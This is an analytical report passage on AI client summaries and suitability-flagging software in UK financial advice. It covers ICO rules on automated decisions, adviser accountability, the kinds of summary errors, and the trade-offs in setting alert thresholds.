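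The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

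The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explained that phrase in draft guidance of March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the human should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome, with the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
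- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

This has to happen in every case, before the decision takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. The firm should also record how the human took part. The guidance was still a draft in the spring, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed it as forthcoming on 13 November.

On the draft's approach, the rules would probably apply to advice as follows.

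| Situation | Would the UK rules on automated decisions apply? |
|---|---|
| An adviser reads the file, uses the AI summary and decides | No, because a person takes the decision |
| An adviser signs an AI-drafted recommendation without considering it | Arguably. The human involvement is a token, but the client can refuse the advice, so its effect on her may not be significant enough |
| Software moves the client's money and nobody reviews it | Probably, if the effect on her finances is significant |
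| Software assesses would-be clients and turns some away | Possibly, depending on what the refusal costs them |
| Software rejects anyone with less than £50,000, a limit set by the firm | Probably not, because it only applies a rule that a person made |

Where the rules apply, the client is entitled to information about the decision and can make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The conditions are tighter for health data. If the old note says she needs to adapt her home because of arthritis, a firm could base a solely automated decision on it only in limited circumstances, such as with her explicit consent.

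EPIC, a US privacy group, complained to the ICO that such narrow guidance leaves a loophole for a human who presses a button while software makes the meaningful decisions. The ICO's criteria rule this out on paper, because pressing a button is not meaningful involvement, but firms classify themselves. When the ICO examined recruitment tools, it found that most employers thought they were using them only to support decisions. Its draft impact assessment (ICO, 2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

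An adviser who always agrees with the AI may be responsible in name only. Data Protection Report (2019), summarising the ICO's thinking at the time, noted that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the AI and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output. Agreement alone is weak evidence of nominal responsibility, because the AI may usually be right.

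Passing the data protection test is no defence to a complaint that the fund was wrong for the client.

### Ruth and Colin

If Ruth and Colin have the same qualifications and can both reject the draft, they differ little in authority and competence.

Ruth and Colin differ most on information and time. In a working day of seven and a half hours, Ruth has an average of ninety minutes per case and Colin has fifteen. If it takes forty minutes to read a client's notes properly, Colin would need twenty hours to read the notes for his thirty cases, so giving him access to them would not be enough.

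The workload also gives him a reason to approve, even if nobody at the firm pressures him to. If he spends an hour following up one doubt, he uses the time meant for four clients.

Ruth's approval is real, but it may still be wrong. If she signs without opening the note, it is fair to blame her. If she opens it, rings the client and learns that the note is out of date, the fund may be suitable after all. Her signature looks the same either way, which is a good reason to record what she read and whom she asked.

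Colin bears some blame, because he could have noticed that the summary gave no retirement date and spent five minutes calling the client. Calling all thirty clients would have taken two and a half hours, but he could have called the few whose money would be hard to get back. It is reasonable to criticise him for missing this case, but his firm can't reasonably count on a check that works only when a rushed adviser happens to notice that information is missing.

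Colin's approval should fail the ICO's test if he signs without thinking. If he studies the summary carefully for fifteen minutes, the result is less clear, because he has considered the data on which the recommendation was based. But that data never included the missing note, so he might be meaningfully involved for the purposes of data protection law and still have had no realistic chance of protecting the client from the omission.

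### Does accepting the job mean accepting the risk?

One could object that Colin deserves less sympathy because he chose a regulated profession, passed its exams and takes its pay, and clients rely on his name. Other professions hold their members responsible on the same terms. Elish quotes the US rule that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

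The objection is partly right. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who criticize scapegoating, accept that a military commander can be culpable for knowingly deploying an unpredictable system that then kills civilians. The commander does not need to understand how the system works, but must know that nobody can predict what it will do. Similarly, an adviser who relies on the summary tool despite knowing that it drops old notes cannot blame the tool.

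But that argument depends on what the person knew and was free to decide. Nobody told Colin about the omissions, and he did not choose the tool or the target of thirty cases. The executive who chose them is a closer match for the commander. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, applies similar reasoning to the companies that build AI. It objects that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and argues that responsibility for preventing harm should lie with those best able to prevent it. In Colin's firm, that is whoever sets the workload and decides whether advisers can open the notes.

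Another problem with the objection is that accepting a risk does not reduce it. An insurer can agree to pay for fire damage without being able to put out the fire. Colin can agree to take the blame for unsuitable advice, but his agreement neither helps him find a note he cannot open nor makes his client safer.

After a month of thirty cases a day, the adviser knows that he is approving plans he cannot check, and each further signature is harder to excuse. He can decline to sign the cases he cannot judge, although he may lose his job. He can also tell the responsible senior manager in writing what he cannot see and how long a proper check would take, after which the manager can no longer claim ignorance.

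## How can an AI summary of a client's history mislead the adviser?

Colin could have checked every sentence of the client summary he received and found no mistake, but the summary left out an old meeting note about the client possibly stopping work at 63 and needing £60,000 to adapt her home.

Software can lose a detail at several points between the client's words and the adviser's screen. It can also add things the client never said, or report a passing thought as a firm plan.

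### Where the note can get lost

A summary tool normally works in five steps: transcription, retrieval, selection, compression and drafting. A single request to a language model may now cover the last three, but each can still go wrong in its own way.

Transcribing speech or scanned handwriting can introduce mistakes, some of them obvious. In an example from *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an AI scribe drafting a medical note from a spoken consultation turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. A wrong number is harder to spot. If the tool transcribes "sixty-three" as "sixty-six", the sentence still makes sense, and the client appears to be retiring just as she can access the money in her fund. Transcripts can also lose tone. Woodfall points out in *AI can transcribe client convos — but it fails to understand them* that these tools usually remove the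 "ums" and false starts that can show a client is unsure.

Retrieval determines which documents the model receives. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) studied a hospital tool that could handle only 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, including its own output. One physician complained that this restricted the summary to two notes. Newer models can read far more, but to save money, a firm may still have its tool search the file instead of reading all of it. A search for "retirement" could miss a note headed "Bathroom and ramp", and no search will find a handwritten page that nobody scanned.

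Selection means choosing the facts that seem important. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, distinguishes this from transcription, because deciding what a record can safely leave out takes judgement. In financial advice, which facts matter also depends on the recommendation, which may not have been made yet. If the adviser had meant to keep the client's pension in funds she could sell on any day, her building plans would have mattered much less. A tool that writes its summary before anyone proposes the five-year fund has little basis for putting those plans first.

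An AI summary can leave out important details even from the facts it keeps. "May stop work at 63 and need £60,000 to adapt her home" could become "considering retirement and home improvements". The shorter version is true, but the adviser can no longer compare the £60,000 with the £40,000 the client could access, or age 63 with age 66.

When the model drafts the summary, it can then replace missing information with a false claim. If the selected facts include no planned spending, it may write that "the client has no short-term need for capital", even though nobody had established this.

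A firm can find where its tool lost the note by checking the transcript, then the documents the model received, and then the summary. This is worth doing before paying for a better model, which would not help if the current model never received the note.

### Six kinds of error

The table shows how each kind of error might look in the invented client's case, with a few extra details added to her file.

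| Error | In the file | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | She may stop work at 63 and need £60,000 | Nothing about either |
| Invention | No mention of an inheritance | "Expects to inherit from her mother" |
| Merged people or dates | Her sister, also a client, plans to work until 67 | "Plans to work until 67" |
| Outdated fact stated as current | An old form gives a full-time salary, and a later email mentions part-time work | "Works full time" |
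| Lost uncertainty | She "may stop work" at 63 | "Will retire at 63" |
| Changed emphasis | Her main worry is getting at her money, though she would like some growth | "Seeks growth", with the worry in the last line |

Most of the ways an AI summary can mislead an adviser have close parallels in medicine. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined notes that three commercial AI scribes wrote from the same consultations. One note attributed a grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother. Another recorded a heart test as done when the clinic still had to arrange it, and a third turned a choice between two antibiotics into two prescriptions. One left out the clinician's instruction to stay off work.

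An AI summary can confuse similar financial terms. For *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), an investment practitioner read AI-written memos and found that some treated operating cash flow and free cash flow as the same thing, although free cash flow is what remains after the company has paid for investment. An adviser's tool could likewise confuse a pension's current value with its transfer value, which may be lower after exit charges.

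Outdated facts are a particular danger because clients keep revising their figures. In *TrackMem*, Cheung, Gupta and colleagues (2026) generated 15 long investment conversations and asked models for the current value of figures the speakers had changed. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 82% even when it had the whole transcript. It often picked a figure the speaker had since replaced, so giving a model the complete file does not solve this problem.

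An AI summary can mislead by changing the emphasis, which is hard to prove from one summary because every sentence may be true. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for this by swapping the gender in the care records of 617 older people in London and comparing the summaries. Google's Gemma played down women's needs more often than men's and described men more directly. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender difference. Both models date from 2024, and since they behaved so differently, an advice firm would need to run the same test on the model it uses. In a client summary, a softer description of a woman's health problem could make her capacity for loss look better than it is.

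Summaries also tend to drop the limits on a claim. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts behind them. Three of the ten models tested, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised the findings in 26–73% of cases. In the same way, a summary might describe a client who could accept a 10% fall in one small shareholding as "comfortable with investment risk".

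### Why a missing fact is harder to check

If the summary wrongly states that the client expects an inheritance, an adviser who doubts this can look for the letter or meeting that supports it. But if the summary leaves out the client's retirement plan, the adviser has no statement to check. As Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) write in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, an omitted fact "leaves no output span to verify".

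Checking a summary for omissions takes much longer than checking the statements it contains. If a summary contains twelve statements and the adviser needs 20 seconds to compare each with its source, the check takes four minutes. To be sure that nothing important is missing, the adviser has to read the client's notes, which takes forty minutes at Ruth's and Colin's firms, so the tool saves no time.

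An omission can be hard to notice when a summary's conclusion is correct. In one case from *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of AI on judicial work, a model accepted a summary that correctly reported that a contract was void but left out the evidence for that finding. A reader who hadn't seen the court's judgment would have had little sign that anything was missing.

An adviser who always looks for a retirement date can notice when a summary omits it. But this habit catches only the omission of facts the adviser expects, so it would not reveal that the client had promised to lend her son £15,000.

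### How often do summaries go wrong?

There is little published evidence on AI summaries of adviser meetings. In 2025, the consultancy The Oasis Group tested six AI note takers on one scripted client meeting, in a study sponsored by AdvisorEngine (2025), which sells software to advisers. Most recorded at least 95% of the facts correctly, according to AdvisorEngine's *AI note takers 101*. Mili, a vendor whose product took part, reports in *Oasis Group's 2025 AI note-taker research report* that the test had 26 key notes and that its tool caught 25, the top score. A tool that scored at least 95% therefore missed at most one note, but that note could be a middle name or a retirement date. One scripted meeting is also much easier to summarise than fifteen years of letters, forms and scanned notes.

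Researchers have done more work in other fields. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, asked clinicians to confirm possible omissions from AI summaries of hospital stays. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, compared how 28 models summarized conversations ranging from customer service chats to long meetings. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used visual input as well as audio.

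| Study | Material | Tool or model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes of 142 consultations | Three commercial scribes, June and August 2026 | 31.3% of notes had at least one verified failure |
| Lin and colleagues | 25 hospital summaries | Gemini 2.5 Pro | An average of 5.6 omissions each, confirmed by at least one of two clinicians |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1,800 conversations | GPT-5 | 81.7% of key facts included; 96.4% of stated facts supported |
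| Kahl and colleagues | Physicians' comments on 147 record summaries, 2024 | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 46 comments on missing information, 5 on invented or wrong information |
| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes* | 2,160 items in simulated medication histories | A scribe with video | 36 items wrong, 10 missing |

These figures are not directly comparable, because some count notes, some count facts and one counts comments. They also depend on how strictly suspected errors are reviewed. Fox and colleagues used AI reviewers to decide which suspected errors were real, and the share the reviewers accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0% when a lenient instruction replaced a strict one. A firm whose vendor promises "95% accuracy" should therefore ask what the percentage measures and who decided what was an error.

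Omissions are not always the most common error. They made up 54–86% of errors in the earlier medical audits that Fox and colleagues cite, but only 23.1% in their own, and the scribe with video recorded more items incorrectly than it omitted. This may be because a medication history is a fairly predictable list, whereas a model summarising a client's life has to select what to include.

Human summaries have faults too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, AI summaries of simulated patient records received a higher average rating than clinicians' in 25 of 70 cases. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 reference notes written by clinicians and found that every one had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript. Some of these discrepancies were omissions that a busy clinician might reasonably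 make.

Newer models seem to leave out less, but they are not clearly more truthful. Zhou and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, included 71.7% of key facts, compared with 60.1% for the older DeepSeek-V3. But the share of statements supported by the source was almost the same for GPT-5 (96.4%) as for the older GPT-4o (96.3%). Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralise more. The best models of late 2026 may well do better than any of these, but an adviser might not be using one. For example, the hospital tool that Kahl and colleagues tested ran on a model that was already about a year and a half old.

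### What the technical remedies catch

The simplest remedy is to link each statement in the summary to the passage it came from. Aveni's *7 Best AI Tools for UK Financial Advisers in 2026* advertises this feature in the company's own product, which links to the conversation transcript. Links work well for catching invented statements and details attributed to the wrong person. An adviser who clicks on "plans to work until 67" can see that the line is about the client's sister. Links don't reveal omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. They can also falsely reassure the adviser when the transcript is wrong. If the client said 63 but the transcript has 66, a link from "retires at 66" would appear to confirm the mistake, and only the recording would reveal it.

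Recording dates helps AI systems avoid using outdated facts. Cheung and colleagues built a system that stores each figure with its history, and it answered 86.5% of the questions about revised figures correctly, against 73.4% for the best competing system. Its lead shrank to about four points when a different model wrote the answers. An ordinary search found slightly more of the relevant evidence but scored 16.3 points lower on these questions, because the passages it found didn't show which figure was current.

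A tool that keeps only the newest figure could still harm the invented client. If she said 63 at the meeting and later signed the form with the higher retirement age, the tool would discard 63. But people fill in forms carelessly, and her earlier remark may be closer to what she wants. It is safer to show both ages, with their dates.

A list of contradictions would put the two ages side by side. The adviser couldn't tell from the list which is right, but would have a good reason to ring her. The list works only if the model receives both documents and identifies that they concern the same fact. It can also include false conflicts. Users of Cheung and colleagues' system wrote figures as both 0.08 and 8%, which a crude comparison would treat as different numbers.

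None of these would have helped Colin if the note never reached the model, but a list of required facts, with any missing ones flagged, could have. For a client close to retirement, the list might include her planned retirement date and any large spending in the next five years. If the date was missing, the summary would have to state "no retirement date found". It should also distinguish facts the tool missed in the file from facts that aren't in the file, which the adviser has to ask about. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* took a similar approach to heart failure patients, with a preset list of items and links to the sources. In its pilot, physicians who relied on the summaries often finished their reviews faster without losing accuracy.

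A preset list misses anything its writers did not think of, such as the loan to the son. Lin and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences clinicians would include in a summary. Their system then looked for likely sentences missing from the AI summary, at a cost of $0.03 to $0.13 per summary. Clinicians reviewed ten candidates for each case and confirmed between five and six, so a reader would have to dismiss the rest. An advice firm that copied the method would also train the model on its advisers' bad habits. If the files never quantified the client's need for a lump sum, like some the FCA reviewed, the model would treat such needs as unimportant.

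The last remedy is to have a second model check the first. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight versions of this on pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one planted error. When the error was something added or altered, the checkers ranked the flawed note below the clean one 79–94% of the time. When it was an omission, they did so only 50–63% of the time, and random guessing would score 50%.

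The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The method that found the most omissions caught 36.9% of them and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean notes. If it did as well on 1,000 client summaries, of which 100 had an important omission, it would find 37, miss 63 and wrongly flag about 56 of the other 900. The method is useful as an extra check, but a firm could not treat a clean result as evidence that a summary was complete.

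Karkehabadi and colleagues tried a different check, in which they changed one fact in a meeting transcript and measured whether a model then gave the summary a lower probability. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.76–0.83 at telling complete summaries from ones with an omission. A version that allowed for differences in wording scored only 0.59–0.62. Someone also has to specify which fact to test, and in Colin's case nobody knew there was a fact to look for.

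For this client, the most useful output would be a short entry such as: "Possible retirement at 63. Possible £60,000 home adaptation. From an old meeting note, not confirmed since. Form gives a later retirement age." This keeps her uncertainty and the figures, and shows the adviser what to ask.

### When the summary becomes the record

An error in an AI summary can affect one decision if the adviser reads the summary once and discards it, but it lasts longer if the summary becomes part of the client's official record. Vendors are building their tools to add summaries to that record. InvestmentNews' *AI notetakers roll out new capabilities to defend through expansion* describes deep integration with the client database, which advice firms use as their system of record. Aveni advertises updated fact-finds and draft suitability reports within minutes of a call. Mili describes using its notes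 to prepare the brief for the next meeting, so an adviser may soon be reading an AI summary of an earlier AI summary.

Small losses add up if each year's summary draws only on the previous one. If each summary kept 95% of the important facts, 77% would remain after five years, so a file that began with 26 important facts would have lost about six. Clients restore some facts by repeating them at every review, so the facts most likely to be lost for good are those a client mentioned only once, like the plan to adapt her home.

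A false statement in an AI summary can seem better supported as it is copied into other documents. A summary might say by mistake that the client has "no short-term need for capital", and this might be copied into the fact-find and then the suitability report. An AI tool that later reviewed the file would find three documents that agree, so it would have no contradiction to list. Its source link would lead back to an earlier summary containing the same error.

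Cheung and colleagues report that their live investment assistant recorded figures from its own replies as the user's commitments, until they changed it to store a figure only if the user had stated or adopted it. In an advice firm, a summary could make the same mistake by presenting a cashflow model's default retirement age of 67 as the client's own plan a year later.

Corrections may not reach every copy either. The same assistant used to store a separate copy of a user's portfolio-wide rules under each company they discussed, so a later change updated only some copies. An adviser who corrects a retirement age in the summary may leave the wrong one in the fact-find, and the error will then reappear in the next summary.

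Firms can prevent many errors in AI summaries by building each summary from the original notes and recordings, and by labelling AI-written text so that later tools do not treat it as the client's own words. This costs more to run, and data protection law discourages firms from keeping personal information for longer than they need it. But if a firm deletes the original meeting notes once the software has summarised them, later advisers and better models cannot recover what the summary left out unless the client mentions it again.

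## How should software flag gaps in suitability?

Even if a client summary includes the old meeting note, the adviser still has to notice that the client's need for £60,000 at 63 conflicts with a fund that ties up the money until 66. Flagging software is supposed to point out this conflict. It can miss a real suitability gap, or raise so many false alarms that advisers stop reading them, and a setting that reduces one of these errors usually increases the other.

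### Three ways to produce a flag

A fixed rule compares recorded facts using an instruction someone wrote. For example, a rule could flag the invented client's case if she needs more money before the restriction ends than she can access. The program would flag her case every time, and the adviser could see why, provided someone had entered the planned withdrawal as data.

In her file, the fields for planned withdrawals are blank. If the programmer treated a blank as zero, the rule compares £0 with the £40,000 she can access and passes the case. If the programmer treated it as unknown, the rule can return "not tested: no planned withdrawals recorded", and the adviser can ask her about them. Both versions give the same results on a complete file, so a firm that tests the software only on complete demonstration cases won't see the difference.

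A rule can also use a proxy. For example, a firm could flag anyone over 55 who puts more than half their money into a restricted fund. That would catch this client, who is tying up £150,000 of her £190,000, even if nobody found the note, but it would also flag people with plenty of other income. *Assessing Regulatory Risk in Personal Financial Advice Documents* (Sherchan, Harris and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar proxy from a pilot that IBM ran with an Australian regulator. Experience suggested that a self-managed pension fund was likely to be a bad recommendation for someone with less than about A$200,000. Between A$200,000 and A$250,000, the judgement depended on the client and the reviewer. The auditors preferred to see all the balances in a document instead of a yes or no.

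A statistical model learns from old files that reviewers have marked as sound or faulty, and estimates the probability that a new file has a gap. It might learn that sales of restricted funds to people near retirement after a single meeting have often been marked faulty, even if nobody wrote a rule about them. However, an adviser can't work out what to ask from a flag that only means the file resembles earlier faulty ones. The model also reproduces its reviewers' opinions, which can differ. In the Australian pilot, some reviewers accepted a client's stated wish for a self-managed fund as reason enough to recommend one, while others wanted the adviser to give more weight to the client's circumstances.

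A language model can read the note itself, so it doesn't need a completed field, but it may give too much weight to one fact. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked four GPT models to build portfolios for 1,000 synthetic clients and worked out which client details best predicted the results. Self-reported risk tolerance accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight for most of the models, and income for very little. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, used the details more evenly. Ross and Lo tested recommendations, not flags, but a checker that relied as heavily on risk tolerance could pass the five-year fund because its risk rating matched the client's.

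A client's risk rating is unreliable because people can answer the same question differently on different days. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) argues that advice should rest on stable facts and several measurements of attitude. Under its corrected benchmark, a one-level change in the client's answer would change the advice only a third to two-fifths as much as it does with current models.

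| Method | Missing fact | Stale fact | Contradiction | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Finds blank fields | Finds entries past a set age | Finds fields that differ | Finds conflicts between recorded figures |
| Statistical model | May recognise a thin file | Weak, unless reviewers marked such cases | Weak, for the same reason | May recognise combinations that often went wrong |
| Language model | Can notice a question that the notes leave open | Can notice a later email that overtakes a form | Can compare notes with forms | Can connect a need in the notes with the fund's terms, but less consistently |

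The methods work better together. A language model could find the £60,000 and the age of 63 in the note and propose them as data, the adviser could confirm them with the client, and a fixed rule could do the comparison. If the client never mentioned a plan, they can only flag that nobody recorded an answer.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Three measures describe how well a flagging tool works. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases with a real gap that the tool flags. *Specificity* is the share of cases without a gap that it does not flag. *Precision* is the share of flags that identify a real gap.

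Suppose a firm makes 1,000 recommendations, 80 of which have a real gap, and its tool has two settings. The looser setting has 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the stricter one has 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real gaps flagged | 68 | 56 |
| Real gaps missed | 12 | 24 |
| False alarms | 92 | About 28 |
| Total flags | 160 | About 84 |
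| Share of flags that are right | 42.5% | About 67% |

More than half the flags are wrong at the looser setting, even though the tool correctly clears 90% of sound cases, because sound cases far outnumber real gaps. The tool wrongly flags a tenth of the 920 sound cases, and those 92 false alarms outnumber all the real gaps. At a more careful firm with only 20 real gaps per 1,000 cases, the same setting would find 17 of them and raise 98 false alarms, so only 15% of its flags would be right.

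A single accuracy figure can therefore be nearly useless. The looser setting is right in 896 of the 1,000 cases (89.6%), while a program that never flagged anything would be right in 920 (92%).

### What published tests have found

The closest thing to an independent test on advice files took place in 2019, before modern language models. Australia's financial regulator, ASIC (2019), gave six technology firms 20 synthetic client files containing about 60 documents. The firms identified a range of possible compliance problems. The regulator called their presentations promising but said the results "could not be verified" in such a limited trial. Some firms had trouble extracting text from PDFs and reading figures in tables and images.

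Chen, Sherchan and colleagues (2019) report in *Cognitive Compliance for Personal Financial Advice* that IBM's entry took an average of 143 seconds per advice document, compared with two to six hours for a manual review. Its flags were based only on text, with no calculations. It passed all 20 files on whether the advice considered the client's financial position after following it, although its separate table classifier found one cashflow table and no projections among 489 tables. A pass showed only that the document contained a relevant sentence, not that the calculations worked. In the earlier pilot, Sherchan and colleagues had wanted to test whether advisers considered adequate insurance, but they found adequacy too subjective to model. Their system instead reported which of four kinds of insurance discussion a document contained.

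Vendors of current tools mostly advertise speed, and none of the claims cited here shows how many unsuitable recommendations a tool would miss. Aveni says in Professional Adviser's *Aveni launches AI tool to speed up advice compliance reviews* (2026) that early users of its File Check cut review times by up to 78%. For an older product, Aveni (2025) claims 93% accuracy in categorising vulnerable clients and 100% in flagging complaints. In *AI file checking service delivered to all Simplybiz and threesixty customers* (2026), Fintel promises AI checks on every advice case from August, with human checks as standard. The business providing the service supports over 3,300 advice firms. Briah reports in *Simplybiz introduces AI file checking service* that compliance experts "rigorously trained" the tool.

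*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on a similar task, detecting breaches of company guidelines planted in simulated customer service conversations. GPT-5 caught 78–84% of the breaches, depending on the industry, but judged every turn correctly in only 28–47% of conversations. The researchers selected breaches that were hard to detect, so ordinary mistakes may be easier to catch.

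*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared all three methods on 900 synthetic trading records, half of which were part of a market manipulation. The statistical model had been trained on 900 other labelled records, while the language models got no examples. The last column of the table is a rough recalculation of the results if only 8% of records were bad, as in the 1,000-case example.

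| Detector | Bad records caught | Flags that were right | Flags right if 8% were bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 72.2% | 79.7% | About 25% |
| Statistical model | 90.4% | 90.4% | About 45% |
| Claude Fable | 75.3% | 75.1% | About 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.9% | 62.6% | About 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.7% | 59.5% | About 11% |

Trading records are tidier than client files and suit a statistical model unusually well, so the ranking may not hold for advice. But the drop between the last two columns would affect any tool. A vendor that tests on equal numbers of good and bad files will report a much higher share of correct flags than an adviser will see in practice.

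Luo and colleagues also asked language models to judge 128 orders that the trading simulator had rejected. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 8 when it saw the facts and rules, and 19 when it also saw the trader's explanation. With an added instruction to check explicitly, it accepted 2. The effect was clear only for that model. Still, a suitability report is an adviser's explanation of why the advice is right, so it seems sensible for software to check the client's facts before it reads the report.

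### Where to set the threshold

If a tool estimates the probability p of a gap, somebody has to decide how high p must be before the adviser sees a flag. C_false is the cost of a false alarm, and C_miss is the cost of a missed gap.

- If the tool raises a flag, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, because the flag is wasted only when there is no gap.
- If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × C_miss.

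It is worth flagging when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false. Rearranged, the rule is to flag when:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a false alarm costs £50 of an adviser's time and a missed gap costs the client £5,400, the interest in the earlier example. The threshold is 50 / 5,450, or about 0.9%. Since 8% of the firm's cases have a gap, an average case is well above that. When a missed gap costs so much more than a false alarm, the formula implies that somebody should check every such case properly, whatever the software finds.

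At the same costs, the looser setting is cheaper. It raises 64 more false alarms, which cost £3,200, but misses 12 fewer gaps, which saves £64,800. The stricter setting would be cheaper only if a missed gap cost less than about five times as much as a false alarm.

The firm pays for the adviser's time spent on every false alarm. The client initially bears the cost of a missed gap, and the firm pays only if she complains and wins. If one in ten affected clients did so, a missed gap would cost the firm an average of £540, and a firm that considered only its own costs would set the threshold at 50 / 590, or 8.5%. It would then leave an average case unflagged, even though the suitability rules apply equally to clients who never complain.

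A firm that reasons this way may also underestimate its own costs. In *How not to fall for the AI plausibility trap*, Buckley warns that one review of past business after a systematic failure can cost more than the AI that caused the failure.

At the other extreme, *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2025), a study with PwC Germany of AI checks on company reports, says a system should avoid wrongly passing a non-compliant passage "at all costs". Taken literally, that makes C_miss infinite and the threshold zero, so the tool would flag everything.

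The formula also requires accurate probabilities. About one in ten of the cases that the tool rates at 10% should turn out to have a gap, and a firm can check this on old files. A fixed rule gives no probability, but the firm can instead use the share of the rule's flags that were correct.

### Alert fatigue

The formula assumes that an adviser gives each flag the same attention however many there are. Hospitals have long found that people pay less attention to each warning as the number grows. Their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings.

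Clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, according to research cited in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gives the same range for drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%, but cites a different study for it. Both ranges may come from one old result, so their agreement is weak evidence.

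An override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified decision (*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*), so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. *Using shared clinical decision support* describes a hospital that produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four that mattered. The hospital redesigned the system and cut the volume by 75%, to about 12 alerts per admission. Even if all four important alerts survived, two-thirds of those 12 would still have been insignificant.

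*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians can get into the habit of dismissing alerts and then overlook the ones that could prevent harm. The number of alerts seems to matter. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that each additional painkiller alert made an override more likely, although many were repeats for patients who already tolerated the drug. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of UK hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. That study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and could not establish cause.

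The hospital percentages shouldn't be applied directly to financial advice. A doctor may see an alert while writing a prescription with a patient waiting, while an adviser usually has days before the client commits any money and can phone her. But advisers who wrongly dismiss flags may get little warning of their mistake. A bad drug reaction can show up within hours, but the invented client would discover her shortage of cash two years later. There appear to be no published override rates for suitability flags.

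Alert fatigue could mean that the stricter setting protects more clients, even though it finds fewer gaps. Suppose advisers act on 60% of correct flags at the looser setting, because they have learned that most flags are wrong, and on 90% at the stricter one. They would fix about 41 of the 68 gaps found at the looser setting and 50 of the 56 found at the stricter one. These response rates are invented, but a firm could measure its own before assuming that more flags are safer.

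### When no flag looks like approval

Firms often buy flagging software so that staff can read less. The advice firm Attivo uses Recordsure software to pick out potentially non-compliant cases, so that skilled staff can concentrate on those "instead of reviewing all documents cover to cover", according to FF News' *Attivo Deploys Recordsure’s AI Technology to Evidence Its Ongoing Advice Compliance*. This is a reasonable use of expensive staff, but an unflagged file may get less human attention than it did before the firm had the software.

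A case with no flag is less likely to have a gap. At the looser setting, 840 of the 1,000 cases get no flag and 12 of those have a gap, so the chance of a gap falls from 8% to 1.4%. But the 1.4% is an average over every kind of gap, including kinds that the tool finds easily. If the client's £60,000 appears on a scanned page that the software couldn't read, the adviser learns nothing about it from the lack of a flag, and the risk that the client's money is tied up when she needs it is the same as before the check.

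Advisers can easily miss this distinction if the screen doesn't show which checks the software completed. There is also a risk that no one takes responsibility for a serious problem, because the adviser may assume that compliance will catch it while compliance looks only at flagged files.

Netting (2026) writes in *Why low-cost AI still needs a human at the helm* that no insurer will accept "AI checked it" as a defence to a claim. A firm may also struggle to defend not checking. Lynch (2026), in *When compliance becomes abundant*, imagines a future complaint in which the firm has to explain why it didn't run an automated check that would have cost almost nothing. Both can be right, because a check may be worth running even if it isn't enough to approve the advice. But the pressure Lynch describes will encourage firms to switch on every check they can, and advisers will need time to read all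 the results.

### Fewer and better flags

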